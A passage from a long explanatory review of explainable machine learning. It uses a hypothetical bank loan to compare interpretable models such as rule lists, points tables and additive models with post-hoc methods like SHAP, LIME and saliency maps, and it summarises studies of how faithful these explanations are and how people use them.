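The ten thousand parameters, the applicant's three figures and the arithmetic would then explain her 0.35. Most people would say a bank that sent her all this had explained nothing. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can have an explanation before they understand it, as often happens in learning. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this distinction between explanation and understanding "rather stipulative", since computer scientists would not be working so hard on explainability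 if it were this easy to achieve. Miller also denies that showing someone a chain of causes amounts to giving an explanation.

Part of this dispute is about words. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, by Sarkar, predicts that explaining models may become intractable as they grow. Erasmus and colleagues could accept this prediction but say that it is about understanding models, not explaining them. The choice of words would still matter in law, because if a regulator adopted Erasmus and colleagues' usage, the bank could meet a legal duty to explain by sending the applicant a file she couldn't read.

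### Doing without interpretability

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether researchers need the concept of interpretability at all. She argues that the term has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical property makes an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. In her view, people who concentrate on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook other solutions.

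She also distinguishes the causes of an output from the reasons for it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked to justify an answer and describes how their neurons are firing.

The loan case gives her some support, since an auditor can compare approval rates and a reviewer can check the payment records without knowing how the model works. Grote takes a similarly practical view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he considers opacity a problem insofar as it threatens purposes such as ensuring that a model works in new settings. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu's *Justifiability and AI* (2026) continues the debate by putting justifiability ahead of explainability.

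Beisbart and Räz reply to Krishnan that interpretability may be valuable in itself, because understanding is one of the aims of science. They concede that this holds only for things worth understanding, and a bank's credit model may not be one. They also reply that interpretability, like money, could be a useful means to many ends. This second reply is more persuasive, but a given explanation is useful for fewer purposes than money is. SHAP values that help an engineer find a fault may be useless to a borrower.

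Doshi-Velez and Kim gave what seems the best reply to Krishnan's article three years before it appeared. Their paper supports part of her case, noting that once researchers had formal definitions of fairness and privacy, they made rapid progress without interpretability. But Krishnan's alternative works only for goals that people can state. An auditor compares only the groups that someone has thought of comparing. Suppose a fault in the bank's payment system had recorded missed payments for customers who had paid on time. Approval rates by sex and ethnicity might look normal, but an officer who saw a run of refusals that all cited missed payments could find the fault.

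This reply is compatible with much of what Krishnan recommends. She acknowledges that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. The bank could test directly for the failures it can name and use explanations to look for others.

### Where the authors stand

Few of these authors fit neatly into one of the three definitions of explainable AI:

| Authors | What the bank would have to show | Nearest definition |
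|---|---|---|
| Lipton | A named kind of transparency, or post-hoc explanations that achieve a stated aim | Methods and design |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Explanations or a readable model that help people in a suitable test | Methods and design |
| Miller | Answers that suit the applicant's question and what she already knows | Methods |
| Doran and colleagues | A system that reasons its way to an explanation | Between methods and design |
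| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Details or reasons that a named audience finds clear | Methods |
| Erasmus and colleagues | That the score follows from the parameters and her data | None |
| Krishnan | That the decision is justified and free of discrimination, by whatever means | None |

Erasmus and colleagues' position fits none of the three definitions because each requires somebody to understand something, but their account of interpretation describes the methods definition well. Krishnan shares the aims of the governance definition but rejects its assumption that people must be able to understand the decision.

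None of the seven adopted the governance definition in full. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treated explainability, fairness, accountability and privacy as parts of a wider programme they called Responsible AI. Lipton came closer, writing that for people to contest a decision, the explanation must contain claims that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they do. He added that little of the published research dealt with contestability.

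In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues complained that review papers had "universally failed" to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. This is too harsh on Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who sort their literature into transparent models and post-hoc techniques. But their definition requires an explainable AI to produce details or reasons, which is an odd way to describe a points table that a borrower can read.

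## Models built to be understood, 2015 to 2026

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to a problem that had kept a neural network from being used on patients in the mid-1990s. Researchers had trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another system, which learned readable rules from the data, produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

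The pattern was real. Doctors usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could go home would have denied these patients the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive care, and the network might have rated them as low risk too. So the researchers chose logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

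That choice reduced accuracy. On one of the project's datasets, the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Curves in place of weights

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as accurate as the network and as easy to correct as logistic regression. They used an additive model, which resembles the linear formula for the loan except that a curve replaces each weight:

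log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for feature xⱼ, such as age. The last sum covers a few pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. Training builds the curves from many small decision trees, each of which uses a single feature and reduces the errors left by the earlier trees. It then searches the remaining errors for pairs worth adding. The pneumonia model has 46 single features and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and a doctor can view each one as a graph. A rise of one point on a graph multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7, raising a 10% risk to about 23%.

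The team compared the model with random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many simple models into one that nobody can read. A second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
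| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison doesn't include a new neural network. On the same pneumonia data, though, the networks of the 1990s scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, which would put them at roughly 0.86, level with the additive model.

The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time the researchers could delete the graph or redraw it. In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients got care sooner. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

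The abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the scientific society AAAS, reports that the 1990s rule-learning system had not learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, although the network probably had learned them. The readable rules had exposed one fault in the data but missed others, so reading a simple model is an unreliable way to audit a complicated one trained on the same records.

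Being able to read the model also didn't settle what to do about asthma. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana argues that the unedited pneumonia model is a good one for health insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to predict who will die under the care that hospitals already give, and under that care patients with asthma do have a lower risk. The asthma graph looks the same for both uses. Someone who knew about intensive care had to explain the lower risk, much as Clancey had to supply the reason for MYCIN's tetracycline rule. Deleting the graph might not remove the whole effect, since related features such as lung disease can carry part of it. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves show correlations and would change if someone added or removed a correlated feature.

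The readmission model is harder to call readable because it has more than 4,000 terms. The researchers sorted the terms by their effect on one patient at a time instead of presenting the whole model. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the largest contributions came from 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. Those contributions are exact, unlike LIME's, but a hospital looking for every asthma-like pattern would have to check thousands of graphs.

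### Rudin's argument

Caruana's team showed that a readable model could match opaque ones on two medical problems. Rudin turned results of this kind into a general case against explaining black boxes:

1. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be equal to it, and nobody would need the black box. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.
2. For many high-stakes problems, an interpretable model predicts about as well as a black box.
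3. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

Rudin gives a real example of a misleading explanation. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. She replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and that it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Her objection to the inference is sound, though a score can disadvantage Black defendants without using race.

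The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to stand-ins meant to reproduce a whole model, not to narrower statements such as counterfactuals, which can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin's collaborators also use narrow statements. Their lending system, described below, might show a loan officer that all 700 past applicants who met certain conditions received the same high-risk prediction. They call this a "summary-explanation", and Rudin suggests renaming most post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions".

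Her other complaint, that explanations leave out too much, covers more cases. She shows two almost identical saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps may correctly mark which pixels matter, but they don't show what the network does with them. Her starting point is easier to defend as the claim that no short explanation can convey everything a complicated model does. That is a good reason to prefer a readable model if an equally accurate one exists.

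### Learning a short model

Programmers wrote MYCIN's rules by hand. To learn rules from data and still keep them few, Rudin writes the task as a minimisation:

min over f in F of: (share of training cases that f misclassifies) + λ × size(f)

F is a family of models, such as all rule lists, and size(f) counts the rules. λ is the extra error the designer will accept to have one rule fewer. Suppose the bank finds a list of three rules that misclassifies 27% of past borrowers and a list of eight that misclassifies 24%. At λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.30 and 0.32, so the bank should choose the shorter list. At λ = 0.001 they are 0.273 and 0.248, so it should choose the longer one.

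Finding the best list is hard because there are so many possible lists. Older methods add one rule at a time and prune afterwards, and they may end up with 200 conditions where five would do as well. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) finds the best list and proves that it is the best without trying every one. For instance, dropping a rule removes a penalty of λ and adds at most as many errors as the rule has cases. A rule that covers less than a share λ of the data therefore can't reduce errors enough to offset its penalty, so the program can discard every list that contains one. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and proves it is the best within about ten minutes. The proof applies only to the training data and the chosen λ, so it doesn't guarantee that the list will be the best for new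 cases.

On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this model of who will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the rule list's rates of correct and false alarms are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model, so a stronger result is that rule lists from CORELS were as accurate as random forests on the same kind of data. Any defence lawyer can also see the list's faults, such as its prediction of arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record.

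A points table is a linear model with small whole numbers for weights. RiskSLIM, another algorithm from Rudin's group, restricts each weight to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and penalises each nonzero weight. Its table for predicting arrest within three years has five lines. For example, people aged 18 to 24 at release get one point, and people aged 40 or over lose one. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 26.9%, and a total of 3 to 88.1%. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression and trial and error both seldom work as well. One of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months trying to build a table by hand.

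### The loan as a points table

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a table of points. Every applicant starts with 10 points and needs at least 6 for approval. An applicant loses 2 points for each missed payment and 1 for every full 10 percentage points by which debts exceed 30% of income. An income above 40,000 adds 1 point.

| | The applicant | With one missed payment | With none |
|---|---|---|---|
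| Starting points | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Missed payments | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Debts at 50% of income | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Income of 45,000 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The bank could print this table on the refusal letter. If the missed payments belong to another customer, the applicant can see the error. Unlike any version of LIME or SHAP, the table also lets her prove that the error caused the refusal, since she would have had 9 points without it.

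The table doesn't guarantee recourse. If the missed payments are hers, paying off every debt would raise her total only to 5, whereas the network would have approved her with debts at 30% of her income. She understands her position better, but she is worse off than under the black box.

She might also notice that with two missed payments she would have had 5 points, and that repaying 100 of her debts would then have raised her score to 6. Her debts of 22,500 are exactly half her income, so the repayment would have taken her just under the 50% line. The bank would learn almost nothing from such a small repayment about whether she will repay a loan. Companies sometimes argue that models should stay secret because people would exploit such thresholds. Rudin answers that if people can raise a score without becoming better borrowers, the score is badly designed. Here the bank could deduct points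 in smaller steps.

### The credit challenge of 2018

The bank still needs to know whether a table would predict as well as its network. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public contest on almost the same question. It released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity loans, with 23 features each, and asked entrants to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind within two years. Rudin recalls that the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. When FICO announced the winners, it described the task more neutrally, as building models that were both accurate and explainable.

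A team from IBM took first place with a model of two rules, each with three conditions. The model was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model of any kind, as Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Explainability 360*. The judging favoured simple models because it mainly tested how easily experts could simulate a model. Data scientists saw each entry's explanations without its predictions and had to work out what those predictions were. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%.

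The rules came from an algorithm that Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) describe in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*. Like CORELS, it trades accuracy against simplicity, but the order of its rules doesn't matter, because satisfying any one of them is enough for approval. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) applied it to the same data and got a slightly different pair of rules, with 71% accuracy. One rule checks several signs of general creditworthiness, including accounts more than four years old on average. The other approves people with low debts and no credit inquiries in the past two years.

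A team from Duke University, which included Rudin, received a separate recognition award. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe its model, which sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. Each group has a small additive model that produces its own estimate of the risk, and a weighted sum combines the ten estimates. The researchers also forced certain curves to run in one direction only, so that a longer credit history, for example, can never count against an applicant. They then compared the model with others on the same data:

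| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network with two layers | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Rules from the algorithm that IBM used | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The differences between the top three are too small to be statistically significant. All of these models except the rules, which the team lists separately, used features that the Duke team had already divided into intervals. On the original features, XGBoost fell to 70.9% and the neural network to 68.4%. Data preparation therefore mattered more than the choice between a readable model and an opaque one, as Rudin would expect. The figures come from a team with an interest in the result, but they are consistent with Arya and colleagues' estimate of 74% for the best model.

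The contest results support additive models better than they support very short rules. The rules' accuracy is two percentage points lower, which means about 200 more mistakes in 10,000 applications. Their AUC is also far lower, partly because two rules only divide people into those who pass and those who don't, which is too coarse for a lender that sets interest rates by risk.

All of these results are from 2021 or earlier, and newer models for tabular data may have opened a gap since. Surveys still describe a trade-off. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2025), Mumuni and Mumuni present interpretability as tending to fall as accuracy rises. Their chart is an illustration, as DARPA's was, and they write that it assumes complex problems and that rules and linear models achieve competitive results on simpler ones. Rudin would agree with much of that. Her claim is about structured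 data with meaningful features, and the disagreement is over how many important decisions involve such data.

### Why a simple model might be there to find

Rudin offers a reason to expect accurate simple models even before anyone has looked for them. It depends on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same data. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime, and the statistician Leo Breiman brought the idea into his field in 2001. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, give the formal definition:

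R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

L is the error, f* is the best model in the family F, and ε is the extra error that counts as negligible. Rudin argues that limited data can't single out one best model, so the set is often large. If it is large and its members differ enough, some of them can probably be approximated by simple functions that are also in the set.

She presents this as a theory and writes that she "suspects" large sets are common. Her evidence is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well, as they did on the FICO data. There is another reason to expect large sets with loans. No model got much beyond 74%, presumably because people default after illnesses and job losses that don't appear in a credit file. Once a simple model has used the predictable part, a complicated one can't improve on it much.

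But a large set might contain only complicated models. Even if it includes a simple one, somebody has to find it, and Poiret and colleagues note that computing the whole set is intractable. The size of the set probably also depends on the amount of data. Using five datasets, two of them about credit and reoffending, they compared the SHAP values of models that predicted about equally well. The models weighted the features very differently with fewer than 128 training cases and agreed more as the amount of data increased. If more data also leaves fewer models tied for best, Rudin's argument should be weakest where training sets are largest.

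Suppose the bank's tests show that the network and the points table are equally accurate overall. Someone with the applicant's record but debts at 30% of income would get 0.50 from the network, which is enough for a loan, but only 5 from the table, which is too low. Her loan would depend on which model the bank happened to choose. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, since experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, but a refused borrower could reasonably ask why the bank didn't pick one that approved her.

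### Images, text and named concepts

Photographs are a harder case because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A short list of rules about pixels would almost certainly predict badly, so it wouldn't be in the Rashomon set. Text is similarly difficult because what a word contributes depends on the words around it. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in accuracy on images and that the usual measures of simplicity don't apply there. She instead proposes building some readability into the network.

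Rudin's example is a network for identifying birds that learns prototypes, which are small parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. The prototypes are therefore part of the computation, not an explanation added afterwards. She reports that the network is roughly as accurate as the original networks without the prototype layer. But it relies on a deep network to learn what counts as similar, so a birdwatcher can see that it matched two throats but not whether it did so because of colour, texture or lighting. This makes it much harder to follow than a points table, though still much easier than an ordinary network.

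A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts where the bird network uses pictures. It first estimates a few concepts that people have chosen, then computes its output from those estimates alone. At the bank, a network might read an applicant's statements and rate "stable income" and "careful spending" from 0 to 1, and a short formula would turn the ratings into a score. A loan officer who knew the income rating was wrong could correct it and recalculate the score.

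A concept's rating may not measure only what its name describes. The network is trained to produce accurate scores, so its ratings may also carry any other information that improves accuracy. For two people with identical salaries, it might rate "stable income" at 0.9 for the one in a district where most borrowers repay and at 0.7 for the one who lives elsewhere. The formula would still be readable, but one of its two inputs would partly measure where people live. The bank could reduce the problem by allowing only yes or no for each concept, which leaves less room for extra information, and by checking the ratings against known facts. Both remedies would make the scores somewhat less accurate.

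### Should a bank have to use one?

The evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes on tables of meaningful features is fairly good, though ageing. Based on it, Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it would at least make the bank try a points table and it avoids arguments about whether 72% and 74% count as equal performance.

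Two of her reasons don't depend on accuracy in tests. The first is that people make typing errors, and COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of defendants have at least one mistake in their file. With three entries, about 3% would. The second is that secrecy hides what a score leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already includes it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* also warns that explaining a black box instead of replacing it can give the model undeserved authority.

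Rudin acknowledges several obstacles to interpretable models. Companies that charge for each prediction would lose that income if their customers could use a free list of three rules instead. Interpretable models also take more computation and expert time to build, and many organisations have nobody trained to build them. She replies that the extra analyst time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model when someone's freedom or health is at stake, though this argument is less convincing for a small consumer loan.

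### What readers do with a readable model

All of this assumes that people make better use of a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested that assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In the first, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of flats in New York. One group of about 250 had no model. Four groups of similar size saw the same predictions from a linear model that used either two features or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. Only the presentation differed among these four groups, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from that.

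For each of 12 flats, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions better, which a readable model should help people do. But they didn't follow its advice more closely than people who had a black box with eight features, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two flats were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes.

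The group that saw all of the model's eight weights did worst on several measures. The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the flats. In another experiment, participants who gave their own estimate before they saw the model corrected its mistakes more often. In the last experiment, a note pointed out that certain flats were unusual, and the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared.

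This is strong evidence against assuming that transparency helps by default. It is weaker evidence against Rudin, because the participants were lay people with little at stake, none received a post-hoc explanation for comparison, and a short warning removed most of the harm. Still, a loan officer busy adding up points could easily overlook that the three missed payments all fell on the day the bank's computers broke down. The applicant is better placed to notice this, because she already knows her history and only has to compare it with the table.

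What counts as simple also depends on the reader. Rudin herself says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition. Caruana and colleagues chose graphs over equations, even for yes-or-no features such as asthma, partly because some users are uncomfortable with numbers. Arya and colleagues describe engineers at a semiconductor factory who wanted a decision tree because they were used to reading them. IBM's researchers trained an accurate neural network and used it to decide which examples a small tree should concentrate on, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The tree highlighted certain pressures and acid concentrations. After an engineer began controlling some of them more tightly, the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

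## Tests of post-hoc explanations, 2018 to 2026

Rudin objected to post-hoc explanations largely on principle, because an explanation separate from a model can differ from it. Other researchers were starting to measure how well the popular methods worked by comparing explanations with the models behind them, comparing methods with each other, and giving explanations to people making decisions.

### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

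*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues suspected that researchers were relying too much on how convincing the maps looked, as when a map for the label "bird" traces the bird's outline. They erased what the network had learned and generated the maps again.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) applied two tests to maps that are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's answer. The first test replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. That network reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains the original network's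 answer should change a great deal in both tests. If it doesn't, it can't help anyone find a fault in the network, because it would look much the same with or without the fault.

Plain gradient maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would alter the score most, passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation failed. It calculates gradients in nearly the same way but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, a program that needs no trained network.

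Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one. When the researchers randomised the network, the pattern of positive and negative values in these maps no longer resembled the original, but the bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could mistake a randomised network for a working one. A white digit on a black background shows why this happens. The black pixels have the value 0, so they score 0 in any network, and the shape of the digit remains.

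These results count against guided backpropagation and against judging maps by eye. They are only weak evidence for the methods that passed, because a procedure that turned the parameters into a meaningless pattern would also pass. At the invented bank, scrambling the network would almost certainly change the applicant's SHAP values, because SHAP calculates them from the network's outputs. This change wouldn't show that −0.175 was the right value for her missed payments.

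Whether a method fails the randomisation test depends partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed, as did plain gradients. When the image contains only a bird, by contrast, a method that traces edges and a method that finds the evidence will both highlight the bird. Developers still use the original check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). That seems reasonable if they treat it as a quick way to catch bad methods and not as proof that a method is good.

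### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation but favored approval according to another.

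The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and plain gradients. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German loan applications, possibly because these have 20 features instead of seven. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the most important words in the same position. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered.

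Disagreement doesn't have to mean that any method is wrong. Take the linear loan formula, where nothing is hidden:

score = 0.50 − 0.10 × (missed payments) − 0.60 × (debts ÷ income) + 0.01 × (income in thousands)

Suppose past applicants had on average 0.5 missed payments, debts at 30% of income and an income of 40,000. Three standard methods then give these attributions for the applicant's 0.35:

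| Method | Missed payments | Debts | Income | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.10 | −0.60 | +0.01 | Debts |
| Gradient × input | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.45 | Income |
| SHAP | −0.25 | −0.12 | +0.05 | Missed payments |

All nine numbers are correct, but the methods measure different things. The gradient is the effect of adding one unit of a feature, so its ranking of the features would change if the bank recorded debts in percentage points. Gradient × input is the size of each term in the sum. SHAP compares the applicant with the average, and only this is close to anything she would ask about. These differences probably account for some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found. In their tests, gradient and gradient × input were among the pairs that consistently disagreed, and methods gave conflicting explanations even for logistic regression.

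More worryingly, practitioners had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in only 7%. Many gave reasons that had little to do with the case, such as a method's theory or how recently it came out. About a third of the reasons were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better. People who choose by intuition will tend to discard explanations that reveal something unexpected, including a fault in the model.

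The same study asked people how they handled disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered the problem, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way of resolving it, and two tried to measure faithfulness. The sample is small. Finding a better rule probably requires first deciding what the explanation is for.

Different counterfactual tools can explain the same decision in different ways. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared the explanations that several tools gave for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One tool changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including the applicant's sex. Each explanation may be true of the model, but the bank decides which one to send, and its interests may differ from the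 customer's. The paper also cites a 2020 study in which Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP can give reassuring explanations of biased models.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare engineers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. The bank would also have to replace its network with one trained this way, losing a main attraction of post-hoc methods, which is that they can explain a model already in use.

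Correlated features cause a disagreement that no choice of method can remove. Suppose the bank retrains its network every month with the same overall accuracy, but the network relies more on missed payments one month and more on debts the next. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to change too, so a ranking that stays the same has to be wrong about one of the networks, unless it leaves the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general theorem that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated.

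*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) had already shown that attributions to single features can fail on very simple functions if some features are correlated. It instead attributes the output to groups of features. The bank could give one number for missed payments and debts together. That number would be sounder, but the applicant would be less likely to learn from it that the missed payments were someone else's.

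### A theorem about attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, without further assumptions, using an attribution to predict how changing a feature would change a model's output may be no better than guessing. People often make such predictions. For example, they may infer from a SHAP value of −0.125 for the applicant's debts that paying some of them off would raise her score.

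Their theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline cases, such as past applicants. This is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.
- **Linearity:** if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

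SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, with some baseline cases outside the range that interests her. Second, the models considered must be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

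A model with one feature is enough to illustrate the proof. Suppose the bank scores people on their debts alone and uses four past applicants as its baseline, with debts at 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of income. Here are two models it might have:

| Debts as a share of income | 10% | 30% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
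| Model B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With a single feature, completeness allows only one attribution, which is the applicant's score minus the average score for the baseline cases. At 50%, both models give 0.35 − 0.475 = −0.125, so nobody can tell from the attribution alone which model the bank has. Yet if the applicant pays off a little of her debt, her score rises under model A and falls under model B.

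Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every example and every feature that meets the assumptions. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model in the class has both, because changing the model's outputs for distant cases can shift the average by any amount needed.

They state the consequence as a limit on statistical tests. Imagine a user who sees only the attribution and must decide whether the score rises or falls as debts shrink. Specificity is the user's chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling one, each taken for the hardest model of its kind. The theorem is then:

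specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, which exactly reaches the limit. Always answering "falling" also reaches it, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so no way of reading the attributions can do better than either strategy.

The theorem is about the hardest cases. Model B is peculiar, and a bank's training procedure might never produce anything like it. The theorem shows that SHAP's mathematical properties don't provide the guarantee people might have expected, but it doesn't by itself show that SHAP misleads people about ordinary networks.

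The researchers therefore tested trained networks as well, ten on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They checked whether one could tell from an attribution if the output was higher, on average, when a feature went up than when it went down, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

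Despite the theorem, SHAP values still divide up a score in the way Shapley intended, and for a linear model they correctly show the effect of changing a feature. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Anyone who can run a model can also test its behavior directly. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer wants to know whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels where a watermark might appear. If the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

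The applicant's case needs far fewer runs. The bank could enter her details with debts at 40%, 30% and 20% of income and send her the three scores. This would also be a post-hoc explanation, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem is therefore an argument against one common use of a family of methods, and a reason to decide what question to answer before choosing a method.

### Whether people decide better

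An explanation might help people make better decisions whether or not it is faithful to the model. Many early experiments suggested that explanations did help, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that those gains came from tasks in which the AI alone did better than both the people and the best team. Suppose a loan officer judges 70 applications in 100 correctly and the bank's model judges 90 correctly. Any explanation that persuades the officer to agree with the model more often will tend to raise the officer's accuracy, even if the explanation is nonsense, but the bank would make more correct decisions by using the model alone.

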